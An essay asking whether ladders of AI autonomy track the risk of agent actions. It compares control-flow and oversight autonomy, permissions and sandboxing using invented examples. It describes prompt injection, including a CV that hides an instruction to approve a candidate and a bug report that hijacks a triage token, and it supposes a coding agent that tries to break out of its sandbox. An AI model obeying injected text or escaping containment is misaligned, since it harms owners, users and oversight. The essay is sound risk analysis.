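# Do workflow-to-agent ladders track the risk of AI actions?

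## Workflows, agents and the question of risk

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers now connect such models to other software, so that a model's output can trigger an email, a file change or a customer refund. In some of these systems, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and uses the model only for certain ones, while in others the model picks each step until the task is finished. Developers often rank these designs on a ladder, with fixed workflows at the bottom and self-directed agents at the top.

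The harm a system can do might depend less on its rung on such a ladder than on its tool permissions (the actions it can carry out), the reversibility of its effects (whether anyone can undo them, how easily and how soon), and its exposure to untrusted input (text that people other than the system's owners and users can write). Reading the ladder as a scale of danger is natural but may therefore be wrong.

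### How a language model comes to act

A model on its own can only produce text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything itself. The developer describes a set of tools, such as one that looks up an order or one that sends an email, and specifies the name and arguments of each. The orchestration code, which is the software around the model, sends these descriptions to the model with the user's request. The model replies either in prose or with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If it makes a call, the orchestration code runs the operation and sends the result back to the model as text. The model may then make another call, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer, refuses or reaches a length limit.

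Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers for some tools, such as web search, and caps the number of rounds. The developer then usually sees what ran only afterward.

Every action passes through software that somebody wrote, so code could always be added to block a call, log it or hold it until a person approves. The model can act only through its tools. It can describe sending an email, for example, but it needs a tool to send one. Anthropic lists sending an email, writing a file and updating a record as actions with side effects, meaning changes outside the system. The number of tools is a poor guide to what a model can do, because a single tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) can do whatever the machine it runs on allows.

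### Anthropic's distinction and its purpose

*Building effective agents*, written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang and published by Anthropic in December 2024, draws the best-known line between workflows and agents. It defines a workflow as a system in which models and tools run "through predefined code paths", and an agent as one in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In one example of a workflow, a model sorts customer service messages into general questions, refund requests or technical support, and the code sends each message down the matching branch. The model's answer determines the branch, but a programmer listed every branch beforehand. An agent suits a job such as changing a large program, where nobody can tell in advance how many files will need editing. The post also describes five workflow patterns between the single model call and the agent,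 which other writers have since used as rungs in their ladders.

Schluntz and Zhang advise engineers to choose the simplest design that works, which for many applications is a single well-prepared call to a model. More elaborate designs usually cost more money and respond more slowly, in exchange for better results. Workflows offer predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks, while agents offer flexibility on open-ended ones. Anthropic says little about danger. An agent's autonomy means higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors", where one early mistake spoils the steps built on it, so the company recommends guardrails and extensive testing in sandboxed environments. It also describes agents as ideal for "trusted environments". It does not rank the designs by the credentials they hold or by who can write their input. Schluntz and Zhang designed the scale to help engineers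 choose between predictability and flexibility, not to track risk, though it may still turn out to do so.

Others soon treated the two-way split as a scale. In *Anthropic thinks you should build agents like this*, Matt Pocock, a programming teacher, summarised the post for other developers. He took the difference to be the degree of autonomy, a measure he welcomed and had seldom seen, and said it felt to him like a gradient. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a community post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also recommends a spectrum, and defines the difference by who controls the next action while the system is running. Workflows can loop too, so looping does not make a system an agent. In one of Anthropic's five workflow patterns, one model call drafts a text and another criticises it, over repeated rounds. Many real systems mix the designs. A fixed workflow can hand one difficult step to an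 agent, and an agent can call a whole fixed workflow as a single tool.

The meaning of "agent" has since narrowed. By September 2025, Anthropic had settled on "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. That month, the software developer Simon Willison, who had once gathered 211 definitions by asking people on Twitter, adopted nearly the same wording. His *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where the goal implies a point at which the loop stops. Both definitions fit the sense that matters for a ladder, which is that an agent is a system in which the model decides the next step.

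Autonomy has another sense, and confusing the two undermines any discussion of risk. Willison complains that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, likes to call agents "AI systems that can do work for you independently". That describes oversight autonomy, the extent to which a system runs without a person approving or watching its actions. The workflow/agent distinction is about control-flow autonomy, the share of decisions about the next step that the model makes rather than code. A rigid script that runs every night while its owner sleeps has a great deal of oversight autonomy and almost no control-flow autonomy.

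### Risk, and four terms from computer security

Risk in ordinary speech can mean the chance of something bad or the bad thing itself. Regulators and security engineers use the word for both together. The definitions in the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 3*, combine the probability of a harm with its severity. NIST's *risk* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects a long list of official wordings, most of which treat risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. Neither source fixes the function. As *Risk and risk management* notes, a simple product is common:

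risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

When several harms are possible, the risk is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its severity. A known weakness of this formula is that it can give a likely small loss and an unlikely large one the same score. A one-in-ten chance of losing £10,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 million both come to £1,000, although a small firm could survive the first loss and perhaps not the second. The formula also needs to specify whether probability is measured per run or over a period, because a probability that looks negligible per run can add up over a year if the system runs every few minutes.

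A side effect is a change outside the system. Most side effects of any importance require a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to another service what the holder may do. Credentials vary widely in what they permit. OpenAI issues a key that only lets a machine connect to its agent service. It warns developers that code written by an agent can read this key, and tells them to keep the more powerful application key somewhere else.

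A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps a program away from anything of value outside it. One definition in NIST's *Sandbox* entry is a restricted environment in which software can reach only the system resources it is authorised to use. According to another, a sandboxed application usually cannot use the network or the file system. We therefore can't tell how isolated a sandboxed program is without knowing what exceptions have been made.

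Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. The attack works because the developer's instructions and the applicant's text arrive in one prompt, and current models enforce no boundary between them. Injection attacks on databases have a reliable fix, but David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent one. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, distinguishes direct injection, through what the user types, from indirect injection,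 through outside material such as websites and files. Indirect injection can affect a system even when its owner and users all mean well.

### The triage pipeline and the sandboxed coder

Two invented systems make the question easier to hold on to.

The triage pipeline works for an open-source project, where anyone can report a bug. It runs the same steps for every new report, with nobody watching. Code copies the report into a prompt, a model assigns a category and writes a one-line summary, and a script attaches a label and posts the summary as a comment. The model doesn't choose any of the steps, but the script holds a token that can also change the project's code repository, from which users get their software. Because the script builds its commands partly from the model's output, a stranger might be able to use the token through the text of a bug report.

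Most of the invented pipeline is ordinary. GitHub (2025), the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, offers project maintainers one tool that runs AI prompts on a bug report and labels it, and another that scans new reports and comments for spam. Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* announced a triage service that starts automatically when a report comes in and runs in the background. The pipeline's over-powerful token, however, is a bad and avoidable choice. An example configuration from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, gives the job permission only to read the repository and restricts it to a short list of approved labels. If the pipeline's owner copied those settings, it could no longer change any code, but its steps would stay in the same order and it would remain on the same rung of the ladder.

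The sandboxed coder gets a task from a programmer, such as finding and fixing the cause of a failing test. It works on a copy of the project inside a disposable machine that has no network connection or credentials. The model plans the work, opens the files it chooses, writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, perhaps for hundreds of steps that no one planned in advance. It then proposes a change, which the programmer can accept or reject, and the machine and everything else on it are deleted.

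This example also resembles a real product. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a cloud version that runs in isolated containers, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A setup phase can use the network to install the software the project needs. Any secrets from that phase are removed before the agent starts work, and the agent is offline by default. OpenAI has separate settings for what Codex is technically able to do and when it must ask permission. In *Agent internet access*, OpenAI explains that it leaves the connection off because of dangers such as prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets. Customers can turn the connection on, whereas the invented coder has no such setting.

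Any ladder from fixed workflow to self-directed agent places the sandboxed coder far above the triage pipeline. Can a developer with limited time for precautions use that order to decide which of the two needs more care?

Whether the sandboxed coder or the pipeline is riskier depends on how often strangers attack and what the token can do, and neither can be worked out from a system's rung on the ladder. Many people would expect the agent to be riskier, because a system that chooses its own steps can go wrong in ways nobody listed. At a conference in June 2025 the software entrepreneur Solomon Hykes jokingly defined an AI agent as "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop", and Willison (2025) called it the best definition he had yet seen. Suppose that one in five of the coder's runs ends in a useless change and wastes £20 of computing and attention, an average loss of £4 a run. Suppose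 also that one bug report in ten thousand carries an attack that gets through the pipeline to the token, and that clearing up after tampered code has reached the project's users costs £500,000. The pipeline's average loss is then £50 a report. These figures are made up, and others would reverse the result. If only one report in a million carried a working attack, the pipeline's average loss would fall to 50p, well below the coder's £4.

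The two systems in this example differ in who picks the next step, but also in their permissions, their input and how closely anyone watches them. The comparison can therefore show that a ladder may put two systems in the wrong order of risk, but not that autonomy makes no difference. If the coder had the pipeline's token, a network connection and strangers' bug reports to read, a careful developer might well worry about it more than about the pipeline. The worry would then be that autonomy adds risk when everything else is equal, which is a narrower claim than the one people make when they rank whole systems by their rung.

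## Control-flow autonomy: who decides the next step

Control-flow autonomy is the share of decisions about what a program does next, whether to take a new step, repeat one or stop, that the model makes. Suppose a program fetches a customer's message, asks a model whether it is a complaint, sends one of two standard replies and stops. If we count the call to the model as part of a decision and not as a step, the program involves three decisions. The code decides to fetch the message and to stop, and the model decides which reply to send, so the model's share is one third. When a model picks every action in a loop and decides when to finish, its share is 100%.

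This count is rough because it leaves out how many options the model had at each point, and it can change depending on what we treat as one step. But it separates some things that ladders tend to combine.

### The five rungs

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) arranges systems on a ladder of five rungs, adapted from the December 2024 post in which Hugging Face launched smolagents, a library for building agents. Hugging Face's guide for the library's users, *What are agents?*, contains a similar ladder. The guide defines agents as programs "where LLM outputs control the workflow" and treats agency as a continuous spectrum. The table below gives the paper's version, with words in place of its sample code.

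| Rung | Pattern | What the model decides | What the code decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Display the model's answer | Only the content of the answer | Every step and its order |
| Router | If the model says yes, take path A; otherwise take path B | Which branch runs | Which branches exist and what each one does |
| Tool call | Run the tool the model chose, with the arguments it chose | Which tool runs, and with what arguments | Which tools exist, when to ask the model, and what happens afterward |
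| Multi-step agent | While the model wants to continue, run the next step | Which tool runs next, with what arguments, and when to stop | Which tools exist and how each one works |
| Fully autonomous agent | Write code for the user's request, then run it | What the new code does | Nothing, according to Mitchell and colleagues |

The triage pipeline is a simple processor. The model's answer changes what the label says, but the script attaches a label and posts a comment regardless. If the script sent security bugs down a separate path, the pipeline would be a router, which is also near the bottom of the ladder.

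A tool call works much like a router with more options. The code calls the model once, runs the tool it chooses and continues. The model also fills in the arguments, such as the address an email goes to, but this affects the content of a step and not the order of steps. Mitchell and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about this rung. Their sample code lets the model choose the tool, but in their column on who is in control, the human chooses the function and the system controls only how it is run.

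The large jump in control-flow autonomy comes with the multi-step agent, which runs the tool loop described earlier. Hugging Face's pseudocode for it is only a few lines long, and the same lines cover a run of three steps or three hundred. Current coding agents work this way. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares Codex CLI (the terminal version of OpenAI's coding agent), its rival OpenCode and a much smaller research prototype, and reports the same kind of loop in all three, with the model choosing the next tool on every pass.

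Hugging Face recommends giving a model more control only when the task needs it. In its guide's example, a company sells surfing trips. If every customer wants either information or a salesperson, the company should write ordinary code for both cases and not use a model. An agent becomes useful when a customer has forgotten a passport, may arrive two days late, and wants to know whether they can still surf on Tuesday with cancellation insurance.

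Real systems often fall between the rungs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) analyzes the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and reports what controls each agent's main loop. The user controls it in Aider, prewritten code in Agentless and AutoCodeRover, and the model in nine others. In Prometheus, the model picks tools within each stage, while code controls the transitions between stages. Eleven of the 13 agents combine several control patterns, and Rombaut concludes that the agents lie along continuous spectra rather than forming distinct types.

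### What the top rung adds

The lower rungs are mainly about who decides the order of the steps, while the top rung is about a model that can write new code and run it. The sample code that Mitchell and colleagues give for the top rung has two instructions, which create code from the user's request and then execute it. A programmer fixed this sequence, which has no branch or loop, so the model writes code once and the computer runs it once. The pattern would belong with the simple processor if it were judged by order alone, but it ranks highest because running code is such a powerful tool.

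A fixed pipeline can therefore run code that a model writes, which is the ability that defines the top rung. For example, an office program could answer questions about spreadsheets by copying each question into a prompt, running the short program the model writes and displaying the result, always in that order. An agent that chooses its own steps can also lack this ability. For the surfing company, Hugging Face suggests a multi-step agent with a weather service, a map service, a staff availability dashboard and the company's own documents. The agent can consult these in any order and any number of times, but none of them lets it run code. Judging by the sample code, the ladder puts the spreadsheet program above the trip planner, although the planner's model makes nearly all the decisions about order and the spreadsheet program's model makes none.

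Hugging Face may have added code execution to its ratings table late. *Agents, agents, better agents…*, a university blog post, reproduces the table from the smolagents launch post. That version has no row for running code, and it gives three stars, the highest rating, to the multi-step agent and to a system in which one agent can start another. The table in Hugging Face's guide has a three-star row for "code agents" and gives the multi-step agent two stars, the same as a single tool call, even though the agent can make hundreds of free choices in a loop and a tool call is one choice from a menu.

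There is a reasonable case for treating code separately. On the lower rungs people fix the list of possible steps, but a model that writes code can add to that list. Its code can also contain loops and branches, which give the model some control over the order of steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and they note that on the first four rungs developers control the code a system can reach and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. But a developer can run the spreadsheet program's code on a machine with no network connection, and the program would then match the sample code for the top rung without meeting the definition. The developer can change whether it meets the definition by changing the limits on the code tool, without changing the order of the steps. This matters for Mitchell and colleagues'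 broader claim that risk to people rises with autonomy, because a system can reach the top rung through its tools alone.

### Whether anyone is watching

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, which the previous section called oversight autonomy. They define five levels by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a choice, they imagine an agent whose model, tools, computer and request stay the same while only the user's role changes. In their example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

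| User's role | How the work goes | Controls the user needs | Example as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps on request | Power to start or approve each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Power to edit the agent's work or take it over, and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
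| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs | An emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist |

The triage pipeline is near the bottom of the five-rung ladder but at the top of this one. Nobody reviews its labels or comments before the script posts them, and the owner's only control is to switch the pipeline off. It doesn't fit the observer level perfectly, because Feng and colleagues describe an agent at that level as making its own plans, and the pipeline makes none. Their definitions still cover it, because they count any software that includes an AI model and acts in some environment as an agent, and they measure its autonomy by how little it involves the user.

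The reverse combination is just as easy to build. A coding agent can choose every command itself and still have to wait for its user to approve each one. The model then has almost all the control-flow autonomy, but the system has very little oversight autonomy. The sandboxed coder has more oversight autonomy because its programmer leaves it alone during the run and accepts or rejects the result at the end.

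On Feng and colleagues' scale, the "user" can be another AI agent. A system that checks every action with a second model would therefore have an involved user and a low level of autonomy, even if no person ever looked at it. Its oversight autonomy would be high in the sense used here, because that counts only oversight by people.

Unattended pipelines seem to be common. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) studied 6,003 public templates that use a language model on n8n, a platform where people build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. They followed the connections from each model for up to six steps to see whether its output could reach an outside action, such as sending a message. In about 27% of the templates, the output could reach such an action with nothing in between. In another 42%, at least one route ran through ordinary program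 logic, such as a condition or a format check, but none ran through a person. Only 167 templates, fewer than 3%, had a detectable step that required a person's approval.

These figures describe how the workflows were designed, not how they ran. Public templates include many tutorials and demonstrations, and the strict criteria for an approval step may have missed some. About 17% of the templates have planning or agentic execution as their main task, so not all are low in control-flow autonomy. Even so, the templates show that a workflow's place on one scale is a poor guide to its place on the other. Tang and colleagues contrast a workflow that saves a model's reply to an email as a draft with one that sends the reply. The two can be identical until the last step, and the model doesn't decide the order of steps in either, but only the first lets a person decide whether to send the reply.

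Someone who calls a system "autonomous" may mean either of these, or something looser. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that "agent" still had no widely accepted definition. It treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of being an agent and defines it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Guidance could come from a person or from a programmer's fixed sequence, so this definition could refer to either scale.

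### Capability is a separate matter

How well a system performs its task is a third question. Giving the model more control doesn't always make the system do more. A developer can use the strongest available model as a simple processor, or put a weak one in charge of a loop.

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model is often the wrong part of a system to decide the order of steps. Its example is a program that fetches eight web pages and summarises each one. Three lines of ordinary code will visit every page exactly once. A model in charge of the same job may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, because each decision could be wrong. Small error rates add up over a long run. A model that chose correctly 99% of the time would get through 100 decisions without a mistake only about 37% of the time, assuming its errors were independent and nothing corrected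 them.

Qi and colleagues tested their own system on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. With code running the main loop and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, it succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The comparison is not controlled, since the two systems may differ in much more than what runs the loop, but it does show that a system can give its model less control and still do very well. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may direct exploratory work with no known structure better than code does.

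### Hard cases

A router might read customers' messages and either send a help page or delete the customer's account. The model makes one choice between two branches that a programmer wrote, so control-flow autonomy is low, and it would be equally low if the second branch only archived the message. In an appendix, Mitchell and colleagues describe routers as systems that may choose "incorrect but reversible actions". That is true of many routers, but a programmer can put any function behind a branch. A system's place on the router rung therefore doesn't show how much harm a wrong choice could do.

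A fixed sequence can also let the model choose a tool's arguments. Suppose a pipeline always ends by sending one email, and the model writes both the address and the text. The model has no control over the order of steps, but it could send confidential information to anyone. The ladder has no clear place for this system, which does more than display an answer but doesn't let the model choose the tool.

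Content that a model supplies can affect which steps run. Tang and colleagues describe a template in which a model extracts the supplier and the amounts from an invoice's text. Code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with a database and picks a branch, and ambiguous cases go to a person. The model never names a branch, but an amount it misreads can change which one runs. It seems fairest to credit that decision to the code, because a programmer wrote the rule that maps amounts to branches. But a score of zero is misleading when the argument is itself a program. The model might write a script with twenty operations and several loops, which the pipeline would run as a single step. We would have to count the operations inside the script to see who decided their order.

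The same problem arises when a self-directed agent is one step of a fixed pipeline. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) describes such a design for modelling debris flows. Code fixes the overall sequence, and agents work only where adaptive reasoning helps, since an agent in charge of everything would have to rediscover the correct order on every run. Suppose a pipeline has five steps, one of which is an agent that takes 40 actions. If we count only pipeline-level decisions, the code makes all six (five steps and a stop), and the model's share is zero. If we also count the agent's 40 actions and its decision to finish, the model makes 41 of 47 decisions, or 87%. The higher figure is more useful for judging what the system might do, because the fixed steps control what the agent receives and what happens to its output, but not what it does with its tools.

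A step limit leaves most decisions to the model. If an agent has a limit of 20 actions and uses them all, the model has chosen every action and the code has only decided to stop, so the model has made 20 of the 21 decisions. *Workflow vs. Agent* similarly treats a system that halts after the same tool has failed three times as an agent with a small piece of workflow inside it. Qi and colleagues would describe the case differently. They recommend a loop of this kind for open-ended jobs such as searching code for security problems, and they present it as part of a method in which "the program governs all control flow". The program does determine when the loop must end, but the model still chooses the actions within it. A limit caps the cost of a run and the number of mistakes it can contain, but the third action could still delete the customer's account. Only a limit of one action would move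 the system down the ladder, because it would turn the loop into a single tool call.

A final difficulty is that the count used here ignores when the model makes its decisions. In some systems, the model writes a complete plan, which code then carries out without changes. *Workflow vs. Agent* treats this as a workflow that an AI has written for one task, and calls the system agentic only if the model can revise the plan along the way. By this count, the model's share is high whether or not it can revise the plan, because no programmer chose the steps. But a model that cannot revise its plan makes all its decisions before seeing any results, so an error message or instructions hidden in a web page cannot lead it to choose a different next step. A person can also read the whole plan before any of it runs.

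## The argument that risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues use their five-rung ladder to argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Their central claim is that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system". They think semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, defend a similar position with 12 arguments and replies to six objections, but they reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can develop their own objectives and lack responsible human oversight. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five user roles and calls for more rigorous controls at each higher level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing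 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest that systems at the bottom of the ladder, which only execute predefined workflows, "may require minimal oversight", while those that act independently may need closer checking and monitoring.

### From ceded control to risk

Mitchell and colleagues' argument can be broken into three steps. People cede more control to the system at higher rungs. Ceding control widens the range of things that may happen, and a wider range means more risk to people.

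The claim about ceded control is close to true by definition, but it treats two kinds of control as one. Mitchell and colleagues describe each higher rung as involving less input from the user and less code from the developer. The triage pipeline's developer wrote every step in advance, yet nobody supervises it while it runs. One of Mitchell and colleagues' main examples is about supervision. In a false alarm they date to 1980, computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and a launch, but it is weak evidence about the danger of letting a model choose the next step, because no language model was involved.

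The claim that ceding control widens the range of possible outcomes is better supported. Operations that seem safe one at a time could combine in harmful ways, and an agent might devise a way around a guardrail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a system that continues without approval at every stage has more opportunities to turn one instruction into a series of consequential actions, but that the implications for safety depend on which actions are available and how serious an error would be.

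The argument is weakest where it moves from a wider range of possible actions to more risk, because the number of possible outcomes doesn't determine how likely any of them is. An agent that can do more things can do more harmful things, but it can also stop, check its work or ask for help, which a fixed sequence can do only if a programmer included those steps.

### What the review of products and literature found

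Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good and harm they might bring. Their sources included research, product pages, industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. They identified 14 values that people repeatedly invoked and judged how rising autonomy would affect each one. They call a risk "amplified" if autonomy makes it worse, "inherent" if it comes from the underlying model and is present on every rung, and "countervailing" if autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. A value can have more than one label.

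| Effect of rising autonomy | Values |
|---|---|
| Amplified | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Inherent and amplified | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Countervailing | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Inherent and countervailing | Equity, sustainability |

By this count, autonomy amplifies the risk for nine of the 14 values and has mixed effects for the other five. An appendix to the same paper puts equity among the nine and humanlikeness among the five, the reverse of the main text. The totals don't change, but the discrepancy shows how much the labels depend on judgment.

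The review is a useful catalogue of ways an agent could hurt someone, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not count incidents on each rung or test the same task at different levels of autonomy, and they describe their list as a starting point for ethical deliberation.

They also let other things change along with autonomy. To show that flexibility is risky, they describe an agent that has access to a bank account and could drain it. The danger comes from the access. A fixed script with the same access could also drain the account if it took the amount and the recipient from a stranger's message. In their appendix, simple processors have strictly limited data access, highly restricted system access and comprehensive human oversight. Many simple processors do have these protections, but the definition of the rung doesn't require them, and the triage pipeline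 lacks the last two. If we assume that systems on the bottom rung have few permissions and close supervision, they will look safer than systems on the top rung that have neither restriction.

The claim that a ladder tracks risk could mean three things. The weakest version is that moving a system up the ladder, with everything else unchanged, never improves its worst possible outcome. A stronger version is that the same move increases the average harm. The strongest is that a system on a high rung is riskier than a different system on a low one. A developer deciding which of several systems to worry about needs this last version.

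### The worst case, with everything else equal

Suppose a company has three tools for closed customer accounts. One backs up the customer's record, one deletes it, and one notifies the customer. A workflow always uses them in that order. An agent with the same tools can take one to three actions, in any order and with repeats, which gives it 39 possible sequences (three with one action, nine with two and 27 with three). One of these is the workflow's sequence, but in others the agent deletes a record that nobody has backed up.

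The general argument is about sets. Let W be the set of action sequences open to the workflow and A the set open to the agent. If everything in W is also in A, then:

worst harm in A ≥ worst harm in W

The agent could take the workflow's worst sequence of actions too, so the agent's own worst sequence is at least as bad. In the same way, the tallest person in a country is at least as tall as the tallest person in its capital.

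Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, comes close to this argument. His concern is human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. He observes that, for a given set of actions, allowing longer sequences generally expands what an agent can achieve. He proposes that regulators let agents take a given number of consecutive actions only after there is strong evidence that all sequences one action shorter are very safe. An agent that reached its limit could consult a person and continue under supervision. He accepts that length is not a direct proxy for risk and that a longer sequence is not always more dangerous.

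Osogami also assumes that developers have already removed any action that would be dangerous on its own. This assumption doesn't hold for the triage pipeline, because a single command using its token could change the code that users download. He thinks an agent should not be deployed if nobody can establish that its individual actions are safe. His proposal to regulate autonomy therefore still requires developers to restrict permissions first.

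The set argument holds only under certain conditions:

- The agent needs every action that the workflow has, including those that the workflow's code performs without consulting the model. If the company gave its agent the backup and notification tools but not the deletion tool, the agent could no longer reproduce the workflow's sequence.
- It needs at least as much freedom over the details. An agent that can email only staff has fewer options than a workflow that can email anyone.
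- Both systems must receive the same inputs and work in the same environment, with the same approvals. If a person has to approve each of the agent's deletions but none of the workflow's, the agent has lost a route to harm that the workflow still has.
- The agent must be able to run for as long as the workflow does. A limit of two actions would rule out the three-step sequence.
- "Open to" has to mean possible and not likely. Training can make a model very unlikely to delete a record without a backup, but the argument still counts that sequence.

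Even when all these conditions hold, the agent's worst outcome may be no worse than the workflow's. The spreadsheet program described earlier runs a model-written script as one fixed step. That script can already do whatever the machine allows, so letting the model choose the order of the other steps might not worsen the worst case.

### Average harm, with everything else equal

The set argument doesn't apply to average harm, because the agent might rarely use its extra options, or might use them to prevent damage.

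Suppose the company's backup tool fails in 50 of every 10,000 runs and returns an error message. The workflow's programmer forgot to check for the error, so the workflow deletes the records anyway and the company loses 50. The agent reads the error and stops in 45 of those cases, losing five. In ten other runs it skips the backup for no good reason and deletes the record, which brings its losses to 15. The agent loses fewer records even though it has many more ways to lose one. If it skipped the backup 100 times instead of ten, it would lose 105 records and the workflow would be safer. These numbers are invented, and they show only that the argument about worst cases doesn't settle which system loses fewer records on average.

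The programmer could also add a line of code that stops the workflow when a backup fails. The workflow would then lose no records in this example and do better than any agent that ever skipped a backup. Fixed code handles the failures its programmer foresaw very reliably, but an agent is more useful when something unforeseen happens, provided it notices.

Agents often fail to notice errors, or notice them and carry on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. The paper also cites a test with deliberately faulty tools. Agents reported the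 problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong answer that looked reasonable. An agent might well miss a backup tool that wrongly reports success, even if it would catch one that reports an error.

Requests for help also seem rare. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in simulated online services, where an agent can ask for clarification or report that it is blocked. Agents did either in only seven of 219 failed runs on the longest chains. These tasks were solvable without help, so trying to finish was defensible. But the benchmark also contained tasks that none of the 19 models passed, and no agent asked for help or reported a problem in 190 failed runs on the longest of those.

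These results weaken the suggestion that an agent will stop itself, but they don't show that average harm rises with autonomy. To show that, we would need to compare an agent and a workflow doing the same job with the same tools, and measure the damage they cause as well as the tasks they fail.

### Ranking different systems

Once two systems have different tools, neither argument applies. The sandboxed coder can't reproduce the triage pipeline's actions, because it has no token and no network connection. We have to estimate the risk of each system separately.

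The first comparison of these two systems favored the coder by assuming it could only waste time and money. Suppose instead that it sometimes attempts something destructive, such as breaking out of its disposable machine and deleting files elsewhere. The numbers below are again invented, with the same loss for both systems when something goes wrong.

| | Triage pipeline | Sandboxed coder |
|---|---|---|
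| Runs per day | 1,000 bug reports | 1,000 coding tasks |
| Dangerous runs | 1 in 10,000 reports is hostile, or 0.1 a day | 5% of runs attempt something destructive, or 50 a day |
| Chance that a dangerous run does harm | 30% of attacks succeed | Containment fails 1 time in 100,000 |
| Harmful events | 0.03 a day, or about one every 33 days | 0.0005 a day, or about one every five and a half years |
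| Loss per event | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Average loss | $6,000 a day | $100 a day |

The coder has 500 times as many dangerous runs as the pipeline, but its average loss is only a sixtieth as large because its surroundings are much safer. With these numbers, a developer who used the ladder to set priorities would spend the most effort on the wrong system.

The coder would produce more harmful events than the pipeline if containment failed more than 6 times in 10,000. At that rate, 50 attempts a day would produce 0.03 harmful events, the same as the pipeline. The developer therefore doesn't have to prove that the sandbox is as good as the table assumes. About 5,000 destructive attempts without an escape would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the threshold, if the attempts were independent and resembled the ones the coder would make in use. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000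 would take about 300,000 attempts.

The calculation for the coder also assumes that destructive attempts and containment failures are independent. It multiplies the chance of an attempt by the sandbox's general failure rate, but the sandbox could easily be more likely to fail when the model is trying to get out. Suppose the measured failure rate across all runs is still 1 in 100,000, but every failure happens during a destructive attempt. There would then be one harmful event every 100 days, and the average loss would be $2,000 a day instead of $100. The coder's average loss would still be lower than the pipeline's, but by a factor of three instead of 60.

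Failures might also be connected. If one run finds a hole in the sandbox, other runs of the same model may find it too, and all 50 of a day's attempts could succeed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping this kind of confinement, and the section on sandboxes describes real failures. Similarly, an attacker who finds wording that works on the pipeline can send it again. The pipeline's owner would probably fix the weakness after the first expensive loss, so $6,000 a day may not be a good forecast for a whole year.

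The example shows why it would be risky to apply the remark about minimal oversight to every predefined workflow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rely on autonomy to set the level of risk. They say that efficacy, their term for an agent's power to affect its environment, helps determine it, and that agents in fully contained environments may need only basic controls. On that advice, the sandboxed coder might need only simple precautions even though it is near the top of the ladder.

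### What defenders of the ladder can reply

Defenders can accept the arithmetic but object that the two systems are an unusual pair. A developer who lets a model choose its own steps often can't predict which tools it will need, and so may give it more of them. Mitchell and colleagues list "broader system access, more sophisticated action chains, and reduced human oversight" together as ways to make agents more capable. If autonomy and permissions usually grow together, a system's rung would be evidence of its risk even though the rung was not the cause.

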